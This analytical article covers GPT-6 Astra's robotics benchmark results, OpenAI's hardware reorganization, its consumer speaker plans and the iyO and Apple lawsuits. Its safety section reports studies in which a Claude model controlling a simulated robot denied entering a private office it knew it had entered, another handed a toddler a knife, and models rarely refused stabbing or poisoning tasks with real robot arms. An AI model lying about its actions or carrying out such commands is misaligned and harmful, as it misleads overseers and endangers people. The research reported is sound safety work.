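Astra led in only two of the five categories. Without the open-ended tasks, DM0.5 would have led by 23.7% to 20.4%. The comparison also favored Astra somewhat, because Astra received written task descriptions that the other models didn't.

The same split is sharper in individual tasks. Astra arranged digits into the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, while no robot-specific model reached 5%. It solved equations with blocks in 40% of attempts, and the robot-specific models never did. But it built a tower in only 2% of attempts, compared with 79% for the best robot-specific model. In one attempt, it knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next. In a mahjong task, it could pick out the right tile but never completed the task, while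 the best robot-specific model succeeded 90% of the time.

There was little reason to expect general-purpose models to do well. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) tested language models on robot bodies ranging from a simulated humanoid to a real four-legged robot. On one set of 40 arm tasks, the models completed at most 5.5%, according to Zhang and colleagues' summary. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 0.9% on RoboDojo with the same software that Astra used. Astra's score was about 25 times as high, which helps explain how OpenAI's plans could change within a year.

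Nvidia found a larger gap on another simulated benchmark, RoboLab-120. Astra succeeded 66.3% of the time when it controlled the robot directly and 74.8% with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while the best robot-specific model reached 51.0%. (The study is probably *Astranomy*, by Yang, Khetan and Zhang, which *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How* (2026) cites.) The 8.5-point gain with Codex came from the software around the model. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) also found that performance depended critically on such software, and that the usual step limits understated Astra's ability.

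Astra can also write a program for the robot instead of choosing each movement. In Nvidia's ASPIRE system, a general-purpose model writes code, runs it, and uses the record of any failed attempt to fix the fault. The system then saves what worked to use in later tasks. 量子位's *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026) reported that after Nvidia switched ASPIRE to Astra, it succeeded on 99% of attempts at 80 tasks from one benchmark and on every attempt at nine tasks from two others. Those figures aren't comparable with RoboDojo's, because the tasks were different and ASPIRE could practice and correct its programs.

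At least one other company's model also has this ability. Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, said that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did slightly better than Astra in the same system, according to 未尽研究.

Astra had mixed results learning from demonstrations. 机器之心 reported that Wenli Xiao, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, gave Astra a video of a person doing a new task, and it copied the task with a robot arm on the first try. But when Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on 340 pairs of tasks and layouts, examples lowered Astra's success rate. It succeeded on 22.9% without an example, 17.9% with images and hand positions from one, and 12.9% with a written one. Astra may have copied positions from examples where the objects were in different places. Xiao's single success is much weaker evidence than 340 matched attempts, though Xiao's method was also different.

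Astra did show some ability to correct itself. Zhang and colleagues tested it on eight layouts of a simple task that it could already do. It still succeeded in all eight when they turned the camera images upside down, and in three when they shifted every movement by a random distance averaging 10 cm.

### Real robots, delays and cost

Results on real robots are less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues stopped their hardware tests because Astra kept issuing unsafe commands, some of which damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. 机器之心 described another test in which Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two. The slot required more precise placement than the bowl, which allowed errors of several centimeters.

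Astra is also slow. One decision took an average of 18.6 seconds in a test that 数智前线 described, and putting pens in a holder took four hours and cost $55. The same article mentions a BMW production line where a robot has 37 seconds to load each part, slightly less than two decisions took Astra on average.

Walking is much worse, because a robot that is off balance can't wait for an answer. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the Galbot Team (2026) found that a simulated 30-second walk required 250 decisions averaging 39.9 seconds each, or about two hours and 46 minutes in total. The researchers had to keep pausing the simulation during that time. Astra would have to be about 330 times faster to walk in real time.

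These limits make it attractive to combine Astra with a vision-language-action model. When Astra shared control with one such model, π₀.₅, they succeeded in 48% of the Galbot Team's attempts on part of RoboDojo. Sharing control also cut the text and image data that Astra had to process by about 45%. 数智前线 reported that in another experiment, having Astra check movements proposed by a vision-language-action model raised the success rate from 5.8% to 25.8% without retraining.

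Many roboticists expect such a division of labor to last. At a major robotics conference in the fall, most participants thought that general and robot-specific models would each have a role, according to 未尽研究. Russ Tedrake of MIT pointed out that companies with robots on factory floors collect data there that general datasets can't reproduce (O’Shei, 2026, *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*). Although Astra had done well in Nvidia's own tests, Nvidia introduced GR00T 2 and other tools made specifically for robots in the same week that OpenAI's reorganization became public (Docca, 2026, *Practice Makes Precise*).

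The evidence so far comes mostly from simulation and from the first two months after Astra's release. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reviews five early reports and describes them as only a partial account, because each focuses on particular benchmarks or settings. Still, the reports give OpenAI a good reason to put its robotics researchers on the team that develops its general models, because improving those models can now improve every robot that uses them. They don't show that OpenAI can do without robot-specific training, especially for a humanoid that has to keep its balance.

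### Safety when a general-purpose model has a body

A chatbot that refuses dangerous requests may not refuse them when it controls a robot. In December 2026, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues cited Zhang's and Nvidia's results in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* as signs that general-purpose models were becoming able to control robots. They tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then with a simulated robot.

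The models nearly always behaved well in writing, but with the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rates don't predict how often such failures would happen in a real home. The difference between the written and robot results matters more, because it means developers can't rely on written tests alone.

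Their study didn't include Astra, but the RoboHarm benchmark did. Researchers at Robocurve asked Astra, Fable 5.1 and a third model to do five deliberately hazardous tasks with real robot arms. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the models explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials, and that 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. If Robocurve divided the trials evenly, each model tried each task 20 times, so one model refused one task every time and there were only two refusals in the other 280 trials.

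Popular AI concluded that the machine itself needs safety limits that don't depend on the model's judgment. Hardware engineers do much of the work of building such limits. OpenAI's hardware team will have to do it from within Applied, while the researchers who train the model work for Chen.

### Did her exit contribute?

The timing gives little reason to think Kalinowski's resignation caused the team's breakup. OpenAI advertised for more people in May, hired heavily in September, and broke up the team eight months after she left. If losing her had badly damaged the program, the trouble should have appeared sooner, and mainly in hardware. Instead, the technical change OpenAI cited concerned the robot's AI, which had never been her responsibility. OpenAI moved the hardware team but kept it.

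It is less clear whether OpenAI replaced her. The company told Engadget in March that it didn't plan to. In May it advertised jobs in several fields, including the two she had run, hardware and operations. It evidently needed more people there, but it probably would have needed them to build a humanoid even if she had stayed. By November OpenAI's hardware team was distinct enough for the company to assign it to Brockman, so somebody must have taken over at least the daily management.

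Altman may still have met less resistance to the reorganization because she was gone. Kalinowski was a well-known hardware leader who had found that researchers and engineers easily misunderstood each other, so she might have argued for keeping them together. But nobody involved has said this publicly in accounts of the reorganization, and Ramesh, who led the whole division, was in a better position to defend it.

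The humanoid's schedule does not show a delay either. Altman gave the 2027 target after she had left, so he had presumably already allowed for her absence. Showing that her exit slowed the robot would require comparing an internal schedule from before March 2026 with what the hardware team had finished by the fall.

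## Did her exit change OpenAI's plans for consumer devices?

Kalinowski's exit probably did not change OpenAI's plans for consumer devices. On 9 February 2026, 26 days before she resigned, OpenAI told a court that its first consumer device would not ship before the end of February 2027. In July, four months after she left, Bloomberg was still reporting a 2027 release. OpenAI's chief hardware officer was a former Apple vice president, Tang Tan, who arrived with the device company io. There is no public evidence that Kalinowski worked on the devices after OpenAI bought io in 2025.

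### How OpenAI organized the work

Jony Ive left Apple in 2019 and started a design firm, LoveFrom. OpenAI first talked about making hardware with him in 2024, according to *Not just one* (Gangwar, 2026). That year Ive also founded io with Tan and two other former Apple colleagues, Evans Hankey and Scott Cannon. LoveFrom would design the products, and io would engineer them and get them made.

OpenAI took a 23% stake in io in late 2024, around the time Kalinowski announced that she would lead robotics and consumer hardware. In May 2025 it agreed to buy the rest for about $5 billion in stock. The deal valued the whole company at $6.5 billion, the price reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's first AI device won't arrive until 2027*. io had about 55 employees and nothing on sale, so OpenAI was paying mainly for a team and an unfinished design, at roughly $118 million per person. Ive's design firm,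 LoveFrom, stayed independent, although HotHardware's *OpenAI's Mysterious Hardware Device Finally Has A Launch Timeframe* describes the deal as the purchase of that firm.

For Kalinowski's first six months at OpenAI, then, another company was developing the device. Nobody has said publicly what work, if any, she did on consumer hardware during that time. When the merger closed in July 2025, io's engineers came with their own leader, Tan. He had been Apple's vice president of product design, according to MacTech (2026), so he shared Kalinowski's specialty and was more senior. Given his title, The Next Web's description of her as OpenAI's most senior hardware executive also looks wrong.

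Peter Welinder, the head of the Consumer Hardware Division, was already speaking for OpenAI about the devices before she left. In February 2026, he signed a declaration about their name and packaging as a vice president and general manager. It isn't clear whether Tan reported to him.

The device group had plenty of people with backgrounds like hers. Apple claims in a lawsuit that more than 400 of its former employees now work at OpenAI, MacRumors (2026) reported. That figure covers the whole company, but even a fraction of it would be a lot of experienced product engineers.

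### What OpenAI is making

OpenAI has disclosed very little about its devices, and most of what people repeat about them comes from unnamed sources.

| | OpenAI's statements and court filings | Press reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Range | A "family of devices" | A smart speaker first; also a lamp and possibly glasses |
| Form of the first device | Doesn't go in the ear | Doughnut-shaped, about the size of a puck, with no screen |
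| Functions | None announced | Conversation, control of smart-home equipment |
| Parts | None announced | Camera, other sensors, battery, moving parts |
| Price | None announced | Above $300 |
| Manufacturer | None named | Foxconn, according to one weak source |
| Where and when | On OpenAI's own website, after February 2027 | 2027 |

The Information reported on OpenAI's speaker in February 2026, about two weeks before Kalinowski resigned. According to that story, summarized in MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026), the device uses its camera to learn about its owner and their surroundings. *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (Constantin, 2026) covers a July Bloomberg report that described a rechargeable speaker with a camera and parts that move by themselves. OpenAI wants it to feel like a physical version of ChatGPT, according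 to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI's first device will reportedly be a 'humanlike' rechargeable speaker*. Bloomberg reported the shape and price in August (TechSpot, *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker*, 2026).

These details come from two news organizations, though dozens of articles repeat them. Both described a speaker with a camera, so that much is probably right. Only Bloomberg seems to have reported the doughnut shape and the price, and either could change before launch.

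OpenAI's own descriptions of its devices are closer to advertising. Sam Altman compared the company's first device to the iPhone in November 2025, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s first device is iPhone-level* (2025). Greg Brockman told the journalist Joanna Stern in July 2026 that the company wanted its devices to be useful in people's daily lives.

The speaker technically won't be OpenAI's first hardware. In July 2026 the company released Codex Micro, a small programmable controller for developers who use AI coding assistants, according to ICAI's *OpenAI Marks Its Entry into AI Hardware with Codex Micro*. Codex Micro is much simpler than the speaker and sells to a much narrower group.

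The claim about Foxconn comes from *OpenAI Consumer Device*, a post on Introl's company blog, which also gives an initial production target of 40 to 50 million units. Forty million speakers at $300 each would bring in $12 billion, an extraordinary amount for the first run of an untested kind of product. Foxconn is a plausible manufacturer, but the production target needs better evidence.

OpenAI won't choose American suppliers until March 2027, so they are unlikely to provide the first units. If the speaker ships near its earliest date, somebody else must already be preparing to build it.

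### The fight over the name

OpenAI originally planned to use the name "io," but a startup called iyO sued on 9 June 2025, less than three weeks after the announcement. iyO was developing a $999 earpiece for talking to AI, the iyO One, and its founder, Jason Rugolo, had met people from Ive's and Altman's companies and demonstrated his products. iyO won a temporary restraining order on 20 June, and OpenAI removed its references to io from the web. OpenAI appealed, but the appeals court upheld the order in December, noting that people pronounce the two names identically.

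The case rests on a theory called reverse confusion. In ordinary trademark confusion, customers think a newcomer's product comes from an established brand. Here the newcomer is far more famous, so people who come across iyO may think they are dealing with OpenAI.

On 9 February 2026, OpenAI tried to end its dispute with iyO over the name "io". Welinder declared that the company had decided not to use the name for any AI hardware, and OpenAI asked to postpone the next hearing until January 2027, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Asks Injunction Hearing Delay, Says It Dropped ‘Io’ Name* (2026) reported. iyO refused because a company that voluntarily drops a name can start using it again.

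Judge Trina Thompson of the US District Court for the Northern District of California agreed with iyO on 23 April. In her *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), she weighed eight factors courts use to judge whether a name will confuse customers. Six favored iyO, two of them only slightly, and two were neutral. OpenAI helped its case slightly on one of the factors by arguing that people who pay $999, have an earpiece custom-fitted and book an ear cleaning are likely to notice whose product they are buying.

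iyO's survey was less impressive than its headline figure. It found that 62.3% of respondents confused the names, but the net figure, after subtracting the result for a control group, was 24%. About 38% of people must therefore have been confused even in the control group. iyO put the usual threshold at 15%, so 24% still helped its case. OpenAI objected that the survey left out its name and logo, which real customers would presumably see.

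Eight trademark applications from Weynorth Limited, for similar marks covering computer hardware, also troubled Thompson. OpenAI had objected to iyO's questions about Weynorth without saying whether the two were connected. At the hearing, OpenAI said the applications had been abandoned four days earlier, which was too late for the judge to consider.

Losing the name probably didn't delay the device. OpenAI had no packaging or marketing materials to redo, and it told the court that it had adopted a different name. On 13 March, six days after Kalinowski resigned, iyO added trade secret allegations and made Tan a defendant. Those allegations could be more serious than the naming dispute, because a company can rename a speaker fairly late in development but may have to redesign it to remove somebody else's technology.

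### Launch dates before and after she left

| Date | Who gave it | Target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | io, in its announcement video | Show its work in 2026 |
| November 2025 | Ive | Less than two years away |
| 19 January 2026 | Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer | Unveil in the second half of 2026 |
| 9 February 2026 | OpenAI, in court | Ship no earlier than the end of February 2027 |
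| 20 February 2026 | The Information | On sale in early 2027 |
| **7 March 2026** | | **Kalinowski resigns** |
| 13 July 2026 | Bloomberg | Unveil in 2026, release in 2027 |
| 30 July 2026 | Brockman | "Coming soon," with no date |

The important change to OpenAI's device plans came in February, before Kalinowski left. Lehane had said in Davos that OpenAI was "on track" to unveil a device in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI aims to debut first device in 2026* (2026). Three weeks later, OpenAI told the court that the device "will not ship to customers before the end of February 2027," as quoted by Complex. Kalinowski's resignation can't have caused that change, because she resigned over an agreement that OpenAI hadn't yet made in February.

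There may not have been a delay. Lehane originally promised to unveil the device, not to start selling it. But Axios' *OpenAI's "secret" new device is coming. Here's what we know so far* (2026) reported four days later that he had given the second half of 2026 as the release date, and HotHardware also expected the product on the market by then. Apple showed the first iPhone in January 2007 and started selling it that June. Similarly, OpenAI could have unveiled a speaker in the fall of 2026 and shipped it in March 2027 without missing either target. Lehane had also hedged, calling 2026 the "most likely" timing and adding "we will see how things advance," as Quartz reported.

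OpenAI's plans for consumer devices appeared unchanged after Kalinowski's exit. Citing Bloomberg, Mendes (2026) reported in *OpenAI hardware timeline unchanged after Apple lawsuit* in July that OpenAI still intended to unveil its first product that year and release it in 2027. This is fairly good evidence against a major disruption, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. The Information had reported early 2027, while Bloomberg gave only the year, so a delay from March to October would be consistent with both reports.

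By early December 2026, there was no sign that OpenAI had unveiled the speaker. On 27 November, RBC's *Создатель iPod объяснил, зачем OpenAI собственное устройство* (2026) still described OpenAI's device as in development. With less than four weeks of the year left, OpenAI will probably miss its target for showing the device. That would be the first visible change since Kalinowski resigned, but it would come nine months later, when OpenAI had a much more obvious problem.

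### Apple's lawsuit

Apple sued OpenAI, io, Tan and a former iPhone engineer, Chang Liu, on 10 July 2026. It accused them of extracting confidential information from Apple employees who were applying to OpenAI or had just started there. The alleged secrets include product designs, manufacturing processes, testing methods and supplier details, according to MacDailyNews' *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets* (2026).

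OpenAI denied it. In *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), the company published messages in which Liu's former colleagues at Apple asked him for technical help after he had left. It added that Tan had always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information. The messages make Liu's continued contact with Apple look less suspicious, but they don't show whether he took anything to OpenAI, and they have little bearing on Tan.

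As well as seeking money, Apple asked in August for an injunction to stop OpenAI from using the information. In September it sought an early look at the unreleased device. Apple argued that secrets might be impossible to recover once they were part of a commercial product, according to World IP Review's *Apple presses court to probe OpenAI’s mystery hardware* (2026).

At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant the injunction. OpenAI then agreed not to use the alleged secrets while the case continued, and to make forensic copies of devices belonging to 14 employees. Davila can enforce the agreement. AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026) reported that, two weeks later, OpenAI had to give Apple more information about its recruiting and its employees' use of devices. Apple was still filing new details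 of the alleged theft on 30 November.

OpenAI, in turn, told the court that an employee who had come from Apple sent more than 100 confidential files, including pictures of unreleased hardware, to personal accounts, then returned to Apple and presented OpenAI's product plans to senior executives. Apple said it had found no evidence to support the accusation.

If OpenAI is right that it has none of Apple's secrets, it loses little by promising not to use them, beyond legal fees and engineers' time. Otherwise, it might have to replace a part or a process shortly before production. Kalinowski estimates that each extra round of development takes three to five months, so a redesign requiring one extra round would move a launch from the end of February 2027 to between late May and late July. Nobody has reported a redesign, and SiliconANGLE (2026) described the case's effect on OpenAI's devices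 as unclear in August.

The lawsuit can't explain the February 2027 shipping date, which OpenAI gave the court five months before Apple sued.

### Software, computing power, privacy and parts

An earlier report offers better explanations for that date. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Ive were still struggling with the assistant's personality, privacy, and finding enough computing power to run it. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that any of these problems delayed the device, but the report came four months before the company gave its shipping date, so the timing is consistent with that explanation.

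Personality is a harder problem on a speaker than in an app. ChatGPT normally answers when somebody types or speaks to it. A device that listens all day has to decide when to speak and when a conversation has ended, and people will unplug it if it gets this wrong several times a day.

Computing power matters because a small battery-powered speaker can't run a large model. It has to send most requests to a data center, and people might talk to it far more often than they open ChatGPT. If OpenAI sold 10 million speakers and each handled 30 requests a day, it would have to process an extra 300 million requests a day and keep paying for them long after collecting the purchase price. A camera would increase the cost, since images take more processing than a short spoken question.

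The camera also raises a privacy problem. According to RBC, iPod creator Tony Fadell thinks a device of its own would let OpenAI collect information it can't get through smartphones. That helps explain why the company wants to make hardware, but it also gives customers a reason to worry, because a speaker that learns who is in the room will record guests and children who never agreed to it. The engineers have to decide early how much processing the device does itself, since this affects the choice of chip, the battery and the heat.

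Evidence for a parts shortage is weaker. HotHardware considered Lehane's hedging understandable because the hardware market was unsettled, but it didn't name a component that OpenAI lacked.

### Where her absence could matter

The speaker's moving parts are similar to the robot hardware Kalinowski worked on. Like a robot's joints, they need motors, gears and sensors that last for years, and the motors must be quiet because they sit next to microphones. Her team might have been able to help, but there is no public evidence that it did, and OpenAI kept its robot hardware engineers when she left.

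Kalinowski would have been hardest to replace on glasses. She had led the hardware for Orion, and few people have taken AR glasses that far. If OpenAI's glasses have no display, Orion's lenses would be irrelevant, but her experience with weight, heat and tiny batteries would still apply. But in February 2026, OpenAI was only considering glasses. It hasn't announced that it has since postponed or dropped them, and if it has, outsiders couldn't tell whether her resignation was part of the reason.
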